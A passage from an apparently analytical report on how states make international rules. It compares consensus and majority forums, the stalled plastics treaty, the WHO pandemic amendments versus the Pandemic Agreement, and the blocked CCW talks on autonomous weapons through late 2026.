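An existing regime may also supply rules that states would otherwise have to negotiate again. For example, when the parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent chemical pollutants add a substance, the convention's standard controls apply to it.

The drawback of negotiating by consensus is that states with no intention of joining an agreement can still weaken it. Meyer cites the 2010 negotiations on adding the crime of aggression to the statute of the International Criminal Court. Because the conference worked by consensus, sceptical states won concessions, although some of them probably never meant to ratify the amendment. If consensus had not been required, the other states could have gone ahead without them.

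At worst, the members can neither agree nor leave. PortNews reports that the UN climate conference of November 2026, which needed consensus, ended without its main proposed pact, although delegates concluded some separate agreements. The European Union and the United Kingdom objected because the draft did not mention fossil fuels. Consensus therefore does not always favour the weakest text, since states that want a stronger one can also block agreement.

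Meyer regards majority voting and non-binding decisions as safety valves. They let a standing body keep working when it cannot agree on new obligations.

### Treaties among a few willing states

A small group of states can often agree on stricter rules than a universal conference would accept, but those rules will cover fewer states. According to Kravik, the states outside the negotiations for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions held around 90% of the world's stockpile. Kravik accepts that the ban has stigmatised the weapons but considers its practical effect as global regulation limited. Similarly, more than 120 states took part in negotiating the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state did.

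By contrast, an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean has only ten parties but covers nearly everyone likely to fish there. Melting ice was about to open the area to fishing fleets, and no body managed its fish stocks. The five coastal states, including Russia and the United States, began talks in 2010 and later adopted a declaration. They then invited China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union to help write a binding agreement, which all ten signed in 2018. It bans unregulated commercial fishing for an initial 16 years while scientists study the area.

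Kravik calls the Arctic fishing ban a striking example of states acting before a problem arrived. The states also had very little to give up, because nobody was fishing there commercially. A state with a large and profitable industry would have found the ban much harder to accept. The case is therefore encouraging for an activity that has not yet begun and whose likely participants are few and easy to identify.

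The political scientist Michael Gilligan has argued that treaties face a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership only when they require every party to do the same thing. If a treaty can set different duties for different states, it can add a reluctant member without weakening the duties of the rest. The Kigali Amendment does this with staggered deadlines. Varying duties helps less where any exception would be dangerous, as with a ban on developing a contagious weapon.

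### The unfinished plastics treaty

In March 2022 governments decided to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution within two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). They missed that deadline at a meeting in South Korea in late 2024. Another session in Geneva, from 5 to 14 August 2025, also ended without an agreed text.

The dispute is mainly about plastic production. Blick's *Le futur traité sur le plastique indigne les scientifiques* reports that most of the 185 countries involved want binding measures to limit it. A smaller bloc, mostly oil producers such as Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, wants the treaty to focus on managing waste. The United States also opposed the draft under negotiation in Geneva.

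Negotiators never settled whether they could vote. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if consensus failed, but several governments objected in 2023, and the talks continued. The bloc opposed to production limits has been able to hold out ever since, and it has no obvious reason to give way while everyone else keeps looking for consensus.

Formal talks on the global plastics treaty made little progress in 2026. One session lasted a single day and dealt only with administrative matters, according to Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*. The new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano, relied on informal meetings instead. Heads of delegation met in Nairobi in the summer and in Bangkok for four days in September. Greenpeace Thailand complained that the Bangkok meeting excluded the media and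 civil society observers, according to News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026).

Cordano also issued an informal text to guide the talks. Richard Thompson, a marine biologist and independent observer of the negotiations, told reporters that it resembled the rejected draft of 2025 and was perhaps slightly weaker. A revised version appeared by early December, and Ocean Conservancy condemned it in *A Gut Punch* for giving up on reducing plastics. Ocean Conservancy is not neutral, since it campaigns for such reductions, but other environmental groups had made similar complaints about the earlier version. Delegation heads are due to meet again in January 2027, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March, when Cordano has said a deal is possible.

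If it is not, the majority could try to force a vote or write a treaty of its own. Either choice would leave large producers outside. A treaty without them could still have some effect, because producers need customers, and the parties could restrict the plastics they import. States that want to control a dangerous activity that does not depend on foreign customers would not have this option.

### Acting before a treaty enters into force

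Even a popular treaty may take years to get enough ratifications to enter into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally in the meantime, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. Under the International Law Commission's 2021 guide, provisional application is legally binding unless the states concerned agree otherwise. Its weakness is that a state can easily stop applying the treaty.

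The best-known example of provisional application is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. The agreement never formally entered into force, yet it governed most world trade.

Provisional application can also help in an emergency. In September 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention would not bind Syria until a month later, so the government declared it would apply the terms provisionally. Inspectors were in the country by 1 October. Investigators later found that Syria had violated the convention by keeping some of its chemical weapons capability and using chemical weapons again.

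States also used provisional application in 1994, to bring industrialised countries into the Law of the Sea Convention. These countries had refused to join because they disliked its rules on deep-sea mining. A new agreement changed those rules, and governments applied it provisionally from the day the convention entered into force, almost two years before the agreement did. As a result, many of the industrialised countries joined the convention, but the United States did not, and its provisional participation ended in 1998.

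Governments have become more cautious about provisional application since a case against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment in energy. Russia had signed the treaty and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators still ordered it to pay about US$50 billion to the former owners of the oil company Yukos. Some constitutions also prevent a government from applying a treaty before its parliament has approved it. Drafters can reduce these worries by limiting provisional application to the most urgent parts of the treaty, such as reporting, emergency contacts and a pause on the dangerous activity.

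### Conflicts with older treaties

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention contains default rules for conflicts between a new treaty and an older one on the same subject. If the text of one treaty makes it subject to the other, the other prevails. Otherwise the later treaty prevails between states that are parties to both. As with amendments, a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only one stay bound by the treaty they share. Obligations under the UN Charter, including the duty to carry out Security Council decisions, take priority over those under either treaty.

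Suppose a new treaty bans the export of dangerous equipment to states that have not joined it, and all the states involved belong to the WTO. A state outside the treaty could argue that the ban breaks WTO rules, which still govern its relations with the exporting country. The exporting country could not defend the ban by citing the new treaty alone, because the other state never accepted it. It would need to rely on the exceptions in trade law, such as those for protecting health or national security.

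Two sets of rules can also remain in use indefinitely. In 2012 a conference revised the international telecommunication regulations of 1988, but Kravik reports that only 89 states signed the new version. It took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, while the 1988 version continued to apply to the others. According to Kravik, the revision has had little effect so far because its parties account for a relatively small share of internet traffic.

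Drafters can avoid much of this uncertainty with a clause stating which treaty prevails. The 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining states that it prevails over the convention it modifies, and any state that joins the convention now must accept both. The high-seas agreement instead requires its parties to apply it in a way that does not undermine existing bodies such as regional fisheries organisations. This made the agreement easier to accept, but may also allow a fisheries organisation to resist a new protected area. The states negotiating the Cartagena Protocol left the question open because they could not agree which treaty should yield. The preamble declares both that the protocol does not change existing rights and that it is not subordinate to other agreements.

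### Has treaty-making stagnated?

Kravik, a lawyer at the Norwegian foreign ministry, argues that states rarely conclude effective global treaties any more. He writes that since 2000 they have deposited an average of fewer than two new multilateral treaties a year with the UN Secretary-General, a marked decline from earlier decades.

The count is a poor measure of how much law states are making. It leaves out amendments and protocols, which should account for most of the activity once framework conventions exist. It also leaves out treaties deposited elsewhere, including the Arctic fisheries agreement and the three other recent ocean treaties (on shipwrecks, illegal fishing and the safety of fishing vessels) that Kravik himself presents as signs of progress.

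His case studies are more persuasive. He examines attempts to write new rules on armed conflict, cyberspace, outer space and terrorism, and finds that many states wanted and proposed treaties. He therefore doubts that general treaty fatigue is the main obstacle. He thinks the main obstacle is that the great powers cannot agree on new binding rules, either because they are rivals or because they share an interest in keeping their freedom of action.

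Kravik gives three reasons why the law of the sea has done better. States broadly accept its basic principles. The 1982 convention gave coastal and island states control over large areas of ocean, so they have an interest in new rules and the bargaining power to obtain them. And negotiators have avoided forums that can act only by consensus.

Events since 2021 have partly supported him. He correctly expected states to conclude the high-seas agreement, but he also expected them to finish rules for deep-sea mining within a few years, and they were still negotiating in 2025. He thought a Russian-backed cybercrime treaty would attract few states beyond its original supporters. The General Assembly adopted that treaty without a vote in December 2024, and it drew more than 70 signatories the following October, including China, Russia and the European Union. It still needed 40 ratifications to enter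 into force. World Health Organization members also adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025. States can evidently still agree on texts, but it is too early to tell whether these will restrain any government.

Treaties on other hazards may lack the advantages of ocean agreements. A fishing agreement can work without some of the largest powers, because many smaller states control ports and coastal waters that fishing fleets need. When only a few powerful states can carry out a dangerous activity, and can do so entirely on their own territory, other states have much less to bargain with.

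## Pandemics, where both routes were tried at once

After Covid-19, governments working through the World Health Organization (WHO) amended the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on disease outbreaks, while also negotiating a new Pandemic Agreement. The amendments took effect for most states in September 2025. The agreement was still not open for signature in December 2026, five years after governments decided to negotiate it. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two routes, because largely the same governments dealt with the same hazard in the same years.

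### The two gaps

European states began holding conferences on infectious disease in 1851, hoping to slow its spread without disrupting trade too much. WHO's members put the resulting rules into a single instrument in 1951, and the modern version dates from 2005. A state must notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and must maintain the ability to detect and contain outbreaks. WHO's director-general can declare an emergency and recommend measures, but states do not have to follow them.

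During Covid-19 many states ignored the International Health Regulations. *The futility of the pandemic treaty* (Wenham, Eccleston-Turner and Voss, 2022) reports that an official review concluded the main problem was poor implementation of the regulations rather than their wording. Governments hoped that amendments would improve the alarm system and get states to carry out duties they already had.

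The regulations barely addressed who should receive vaccines and treatments. Wealthy governments reserved much of the early vaccine supply through advance contracts, which left too few doses for COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. The regulations also did not clearly require states to share samples of a new virus or its genetic sequence, which manufacturers need to develop a vaccine. Many supporters of a new agreement wanted to settle these two questions together, so that countries that shared a virus would also receive some of the vaccines. The agreement therefore dealt mainly with these missing rules, while the amendments dealt mainly with weak compliance.

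### Amending the regulations

WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all WHO members, to adopt regulations by tacit acceptance, which means they bind every member that does not opt out in time. Governments began in May 2022 by cutting the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to 10, and the time before it takes effect from 24 months to 12.

The same Assembly opened the regulations to wider changes, and governments submitted more than 300 proposals. Some were small technical corrections, while others would have guaranteed poorer countries access to health products, technology and money. Negotiators dropped or softened most of the ambitious proposals. The Assembly adopted what remained by consensus on 1 June 2024, one day after the 2022 amendment took effect, so the shorter deadlines applied to most states. WHO formally notified states of the new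 amendments on 19 September 2024, and the amendments entered into force exactly a year later.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the text with the changes marked. The changes add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. Each state must have a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. States commit to helping one another obtain health products in an emergency, but only as far as their laws and resources allow. The changes also create a financial mechanism to seek money for poorer countries, and a committee of the parties that will encourage states to meet their obligations but has no power to punish them.

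Around the start of 2026, WHO counted 184 of the regulations' 197 parties as bound by the amendments. Of the other 13, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had until March 2026 to decide, because they had rejected the 2022 amendment and were still on the older timetable. New Zealand then rejected the 2024 amendments, although its former director-general of health had co-chaired the negotiations. According to *Baffling back-out*, an Otago Daily Times editorial critical of the decision, New Zealand was the fifth state to refuse outright, after the United States, Italy, Israel and Argentina. Another seven had said they needed more time.

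Some governments needed time because silence counts as acceptance only under international law, and they still had to complete domestic procedures. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, Germany's constitution required legislation to approve the amendments. The cabinet adopted the bill on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline for rejection. A state that cannot finish in time can reject an amendment and accept it later. Canada, one of the 13 on WHO's list, has since accepted the amendments, which took effect there on 19 May 2026.

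The American rejection was the most significant. The United States had proposed amendments in January 2022 and joined the consensus in June 2024, but a new administration took office the following January and began withdrawing from WHO. It rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. HHS's announcement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), noted that the amendments would otherwise have bound the country even after it left WHO. WHO still lists the United States as a party to the earlier version of the regulations.

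WHO's recommendations in an emergency remain non-binding under the amendments, as the German Federal Ministry of Health points out. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, also says that the amendments give WHO no new powers. The US health department was therefore wrong to claim that the amended regulations would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The US rejection also showed a weakness in the opt-out rule, because the ten months allowed for rejection were long enough for a new government to refuse what its predecessor had helped to negotiate.

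### Negotiating the agreement

Chile and the European Union proposed a pandemic treaty, and the Assembly decided by consensus in December 2021 to start negotiations. The decision left the instrument's form open. Wenham and colleagues note that earlier wording had called for a legally binding instrument, while the final version referred to a "convention, agreement or other international instrument". Negotiators agreed in July 2022 that it would be binding. WHO had previously used its power to make treaties only for tobacco control.

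The negotiators were due to finish by the Assembly of May 2024. They missed that deadline, mainly because they could not agree on how to share pathogens and vaccines, transfer technology and pay for preparedness, and the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year. The United States left the talks in January 2025. That May, a committee of the Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and according to WHO, the Assembly formally adopted it on the 20th.

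The agreement covers outbreak prevention, research, manufacturing and supply. Its most specific promise is in Article 12, which Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* summarises. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. Manufacturers would donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. Rebel News is a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, but it also reports that Article 22 denies WHO any power to impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates.

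The agreement will enter into force 30 days after the sixtieth state ratifies it. Unlike the amended regulations, which bound governments that did nothing, it will bind only those that join. Even willing governments cannot join yet, because the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

### The unfinished annex

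Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens through a WHO system, and companies that used the system would sign contracts promising to share some of the resulting products. Because the contracts would be between WHO and the companies, they could in principle cover a manufacturer whose own government had not joined the agreement, which would matter a great deal for American companies. But a company has much less reason to sign if it can get the same genetic sequence elsewhere without promising anything.

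This is why the dispute over access has lasted so long. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to let users obtain sequences anonymously. Developing countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines companies made from it. Speed is also a serious argument for open access. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. Requiring researchers to register and sign contracts first could slow this down.

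Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex and asked for an extension to May 2027, or to an earlier special session (WHO statement republished in Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). A further round in July also ended without agreement. In early September the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, 2026). A week later, nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the next round called for binding contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026).

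Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists many basic points that were still open after that round, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, the kinds of laboratories and databases that would take part, and which body an advisory group would report to. A note in the draft also left undecided whether the definition would cover influenza viruses, which already have a separate WHO sharing scheme. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally supports the developing countries' position, but he reported that the atmosphere was calm and the two sides were moving closer.

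The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026, again without a final text. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated that they intended to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly. They will meet again in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. Even if they succeed, states must still ratify the agreement. WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and still took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would begin to bind states in early 2029.

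Governments could instead have left the exchange to a later protocol, as they did with liability under the Basel Convention. But countries can decline to join a protocol, and Wenham and colleagues had warned in 2022 that optional protocols would leave dangerous gaps in a pandemic treaty. They noted that 73 of the 196 parties to the biodiversity convention had not joined its Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources. An outbreak could easily start in a country that had not joined the protocol on sharing sequences.

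The annex avoids this problem because it will bind every party to the agreement. It also protects developing countries from taking on new duties on surveillance and prevention while they wait indefinitely for a deal on vaccines. The drawback is that none of the agreement can take effect until governments settle its most disputed part.

### The two results compared

| | 2024 amendments | Pandemic Agreement |
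|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Two years from the decision to negotiate to adoption, then nearly 16 months to entry into force | Almost three and a half years from the decision to negotiate to adoption; not open for signature by December 2026 |
| States bound | 184 of 197 parties around the start of 2026, and Canada since May | None; it needs 60 ratifications |
| New obligations | Set up a national authority; help others obtain health products, within national law and resources | Plan for prevention and surveillance; support research and wider manufacturing; share pathogens and products on terms the annex will set |
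| Money | A mechanism to find and coordinate funds, with no compulsory contributions | The same mechanism, with no compulsory contributions |
| Enforcement | A committee that assists states and cannot punish them | A conference of the parties that reviews progress and cannot punish them |
| Left out | Any guaranteed share of vaccines; any right to investigate an outbreak without the state's consent | The terms of the exchange, until the annex is ready; compulsory transfer of technology; any right to investigate without consent |

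The agreement took about 17 months longer to negotiate than the amendments. The bigger difference came after adoption, when the amendments became binding on most of the world within 16 months while the agreement could not yet be opened for signature. The opt-out rule is much of the reason the amendments took effect so quickly. If they had needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, they might well have waited as long as the nuclear-material amendment did.

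Neither instrument provides much verification. If a government conceals an outbreak, WHO can ask questions and publicise its concerns, but it cannot send investigators without that government's permission. This may be the most important gap for pandemics that begin with a laboratory accident or a biological attack.

### Whether a treaty was needed

Wenham and colleagues argued at the start of the negotiations that a treaty would address the wrong problem. They said states had broken or ignored the existing rules during Covid-19 because they put their own populations first, and a new text would not change that priority. A WHO working group had examined 131 recommendations from reviews of the pandemic and found that governments could meet 101 of them by carrying out or building on existing frameworks, while the other 30 appeared to need a new instrument. Ramakrishnan and a colleague analysed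 those 30 and concluded that only one, the recommendation to have a framework convention, needed such a convention.

They also doubted that WHO could solve the compliance problem with a new treaty. Governments were unlikely to accept sanctions, and the threat of sanctions might encourage a state to hide an outbreak. Rewards, such as money for a country that loses trade because it reports an outbreak promptly, were more promising. But high-income countries might not respond to payments, and the fund to provide them would have to be large and permanent.

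The main reply is that the regulations could not impose the duties on equity and supply that many governments wanted. More than 60 of them raised equity at the session that launched the negotiations. WHO's constitution limits regulations to certain subjects, such as procedures to stop disease spreading between countries and safety standards for medicines in international trade. A rule that manufacturers must set aside vaccines for WHO does not fit easily into that list. The 2024 amendments stretched the list to cover access to health products and finance, but their mild terms require very little of states.

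Wenham and colleagues mention two further arguments against relying on the regulations. States might have weakened the text if it were reopened, and after Covid-19 many people saw it as a failure not worth reviving. Neither argument was decisive. The 2024 amendments kept the core duties, and governments thought the regulations worth two years of negotiation.

Counting recommendations also overstates the critics' case, because a proposal to improve a national contact point counts as much as a proposal to share vaccines, though the second could save far more lives. Most of the useful changes seem not to have needed a treaty, but a few of the most valuable probably did need new binding commitments of some kind.

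The critics have been largely right about compliance so far. The agreement has no sanctions and no dedicated fund to reward early reporting, so a government that wanted to keep its vaccines in the next pandemic would face little more than criticism. The contracts with manufacturers could change this, because they would create obligations that do not depend on a government's goodwill during a crisis. However, a government could still ban exports, and nobody can test the contracts until the annex exists.

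### What the comparison cannot show

The two negotiations were linked throughout. While they were under way, the New Zealand Ministry of Health noted that they dealt with similar matters and could end up covering the same topics. Governments that failed to get firm promises on vaccines into the regulations could still hope to get them into the agreement, which probably made it easier for them to accept a modest set of amendments in June 2024. Without an agreement still to negotiate, they might have held out for more, and the amendments might have stalled too.

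The amendments in turn helped the agreement, which relies on the regulations' new category of pandemic emergency and on the financial mechanism that the amendments created, so its negotiators did not have to design their own. Because the two instruments were parts of one bargain, the choice of route does not fully explain why the amendments did better than the agreement.

The amendments were also easier to accept, because most of them adjusted a system that governments already used, while the agreement called for concessions from rich countries and their drug companies. The two texts can be compared directly only on access to health products. The amendments contain a general promise to cooperate, which governments adopted within two years. The agreement sets a 20% target backed by contracts, and governments are still arguing over the terms. If they had put the same target into the regulations,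 it would have faced the same opposition before adoption, and the states with the largest manufacturers could then have opted out.

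## Autonomous weapons, where the existing forum is blocked

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Unlike WHO's members, who agreed that their pandemic agreement would be binding, they have not agreed that rules on these weapons should be binding. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its drafters designed it to let states keep adding protocols, but the parties decide by consensus, and several states that are developing autonomous weapons do not want a binding rule.

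### A treaty built for additions

The parent convention contains general provisions, and each protocol restricts a particular kind of weapon. A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two protocols. The first three protocols covered weapons with fragments undetectable by X-ray, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross guide *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols* lists the later changes, including a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, stricter rules on mines in 1996, and a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Any party can propose another protocol at any time, and a protocol needs only twenty acceptances to enter into force.

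The laser protocol is the convention's clearest success. By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The Red Cross and Sweden pressed for a ban, and the United States dropped its opposition in September 1995. The parties adopted the protocol the next month, before any army was known to have used such a weapon in battle. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all later accepted it.

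The ban was easy to accept partly because it is narrow. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Armies gave up a weapon of doubtful value and can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure someone's eyes. Autonomy would be much harder to give up, because it lets a drone continue its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator.

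### Leaving the forum over mines and cluster munitions

Consensus produced a much weaker result on anti-personnel mines, which were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year. The 1996 changes required such mines to be detectable and restricted how armies could lay them, but did not ban them. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of about 50 sympathetic governments and invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, but could not block the text and refused to join. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

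Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, and in 2006 they failed to agree on a negotiating mandate. Norway then started separate talks, and the resulting ban opened for signature in Oslo in December 2008. The United States and other military powers later tried to conclude a weaker CCW protocol, which would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. In 2011 around 50 states, many of them already committed to the full ban, blocked the protocol because they refused to endorse a lower standard. The largest stockpiles therefore remained without any specific treaty limits.

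The six powers in the last column of the table are China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

| Instrument | Main rule | Parties in 2026 | The six powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Bans use and transfer | About 110 | All joined |
| CCW protocol on mines, as amended (1996) | Restricts use | About 105 | All joined |
| Ottawa treaty on anti-personnel mines (1997) | Bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer | About 160 | None joined |
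| Oslo treaty on cluster munitions (2008) | Bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer | About 110 | None joined |

The two treaties made outside the CCW still had large effects. Parties to the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,500 in 2013, although clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. Parties to the Oslo treaty have destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions. The bans also stigmatized these weapons, which probably influenced some governments that never joined.

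The stigma has been weakest in a major war. Russia has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines heavily in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Recorded casualties had risen above 6,000 a year by 2024. The weaker rule, the amended CCW protocol on mines, did not restrain Russia much either, although Russia was already a party to it.

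Some states have also left these bans. Lithuania withdrew from the Oslo treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Ottawa treaty after giving the required six months' notice. They argued that they might need mines to defend themselves. The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected. A ban among willing states can therefore lose members when they begin to fear a neighbour that never joined.

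### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, raised the danger of autonomous weapons in 2013, and discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began the next year, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg. The parties later created an expert group, which began meeting in 2017. By 2021 its members had proposed options including a binding instrument, a political declaration and no new law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let the talks continue without settling whether the result would be binding.

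On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group agreed on a text by consensus. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the laws of war apply, and calls for human judgement and control as well as measures to reduce risk. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records how states judged the text.

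Reaching agreement had required concessions. Brazil complained that the final version omitted references to whether these weapons are reliable and predictable, and to whether investigators can trace how they were used, all of which earlier drafts had included. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, both governments considered the text a good enough basis for negotiating a protocol.

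Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening such negotiations at the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ran until after 4 a.m. on Saturday (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

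The parties agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" an instrument, with a deadline in 2028. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol remains an option.

### Two readings of the November outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". In *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), she notes that states now have a mandate to develop an instrument, which could still be binding. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, and that the procedural disputes had prevented any review of how states were applying the existing convention.

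Campaigners saw the mandate mainly as a delay. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the coalition Stop Killer Robots calls it "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International says states have put off the problem for two more years. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 of them had supported in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

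Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, since the group can now draft an instrument, not just list its elements. But the campaigners have the stronger argument on the most important point. The parties will decide by consensus whether the instrument is binding, so the states that refused in November can refuse again in 2028.

### Why military powers resist binding limits

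Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepted that humans should keep control, but wanted each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. A more accurate weapon might kill fewer bystanders, but that depends on how well it recognises its targets and on who its users choose to attack.

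The United States was more positive about the talks. Its delegate praised the agreed text, but said experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a state should review a weapon it has modified. India warned against stigmatising a technology that is still developing, and said states face different security situations. An army that expects to face autonomous weapons has a reason not to give up its own, and the difficulty of verifying that others had given up theirs would strengthen that reason. A software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one, and inspectors who examined only the hardware would see no difference.

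### Stay, go to the General Assembly, or negotiate alone

The best argument for staying in the CCW is that its 128 member states include the leading military powers. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using these weapons. South Africa, which wants a clear negotiating mandate, cautioned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. The September text shows that the forum can still produce something. Waiting until 2028 would do limited harm if the leading powers eventually accept real constraints, but nothing they said in 2026 suggests that they will.

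Supporters could also try to force negotiations without leaving the convention. Under Article 8, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties agree, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). That means at least 65 parties, and the coalition counts 66 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Some of them might hesitate to force a conference on unwilling powers. The article also provides for new protocols to be adopted in the same way as the convention, which was adopted by consensus. Opponents would therefore argue that the majority could not outvote them at the conference.

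The General Assembly can decide by vote, and its members include more than sixty states outside the CCW. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. States could similarly start from the September text and keep the treaty open to powers that had helped to draft it. The precedent is only partly encouraging. No leading arms exporter voted against the Arms Trade Treaty, yet the United States never ratified it and Russia never signed it. On autonomous weapons, the opponents include some of the main developers.

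A separate treaty among willing states would give its drafters the most freedom. They could restore the provisions on predictability and traceability and add the ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people that Stop Killer Robots wants and the September text lacks. They would also start with more support than Canada had in 1996, since over 70 states have said they are ready to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots argues that the choice of forum matters less than starting. According to InfoCom, some observers and former military officials also think states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW.

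The strongest argument for negotiating a treaty outside the existing forum is that a clear ban could stigmatize autonomous weapons even among states that don't join, as the mine ban did for a time with mines. But many generals had come to regard mines as dispensable, whereas armies increasingly see autonomy as essential. The five states that left the mine ban would probably hesitate to give up a newer weapon that Russia keeps.

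### When leaving the forum helps

Before states leave a blocked forum, they should ask who is blocking it. If the objector has little to do with the hazard, a vote or a new treaty removes the obstacle with little downside. If the objector is a pivotal state, leaving can produce a stronger agreement, but the dangerous activity continues outside it.

A ban on mines can help even if major powers stay out, because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of mines that armies lay. Every country that destroys its stock makes some people safer, whatever the United States or Russia does. But if a single state's programme could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that covers every other state leaves most of the danger in place, and its members may fall behind the state that stayed out. The treaty could still establish an agreed standard, and a reluctant power might join later, perhaps after a change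 of government or a serious accident.

The ban on blinding lasers suggests that timing can matter as much as the forum. The same convention, also working by consensus, banned them while they were new and armies did not depend on them, and every major military power accepted the ban. Autonomous weapons may already be past that stage, and the longer armies use them, the more they have to lose from a ban. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times cites activists who say that drones able to strike without human control have appeared in some conflicts, although not yet widely.

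## Choosing between the routes

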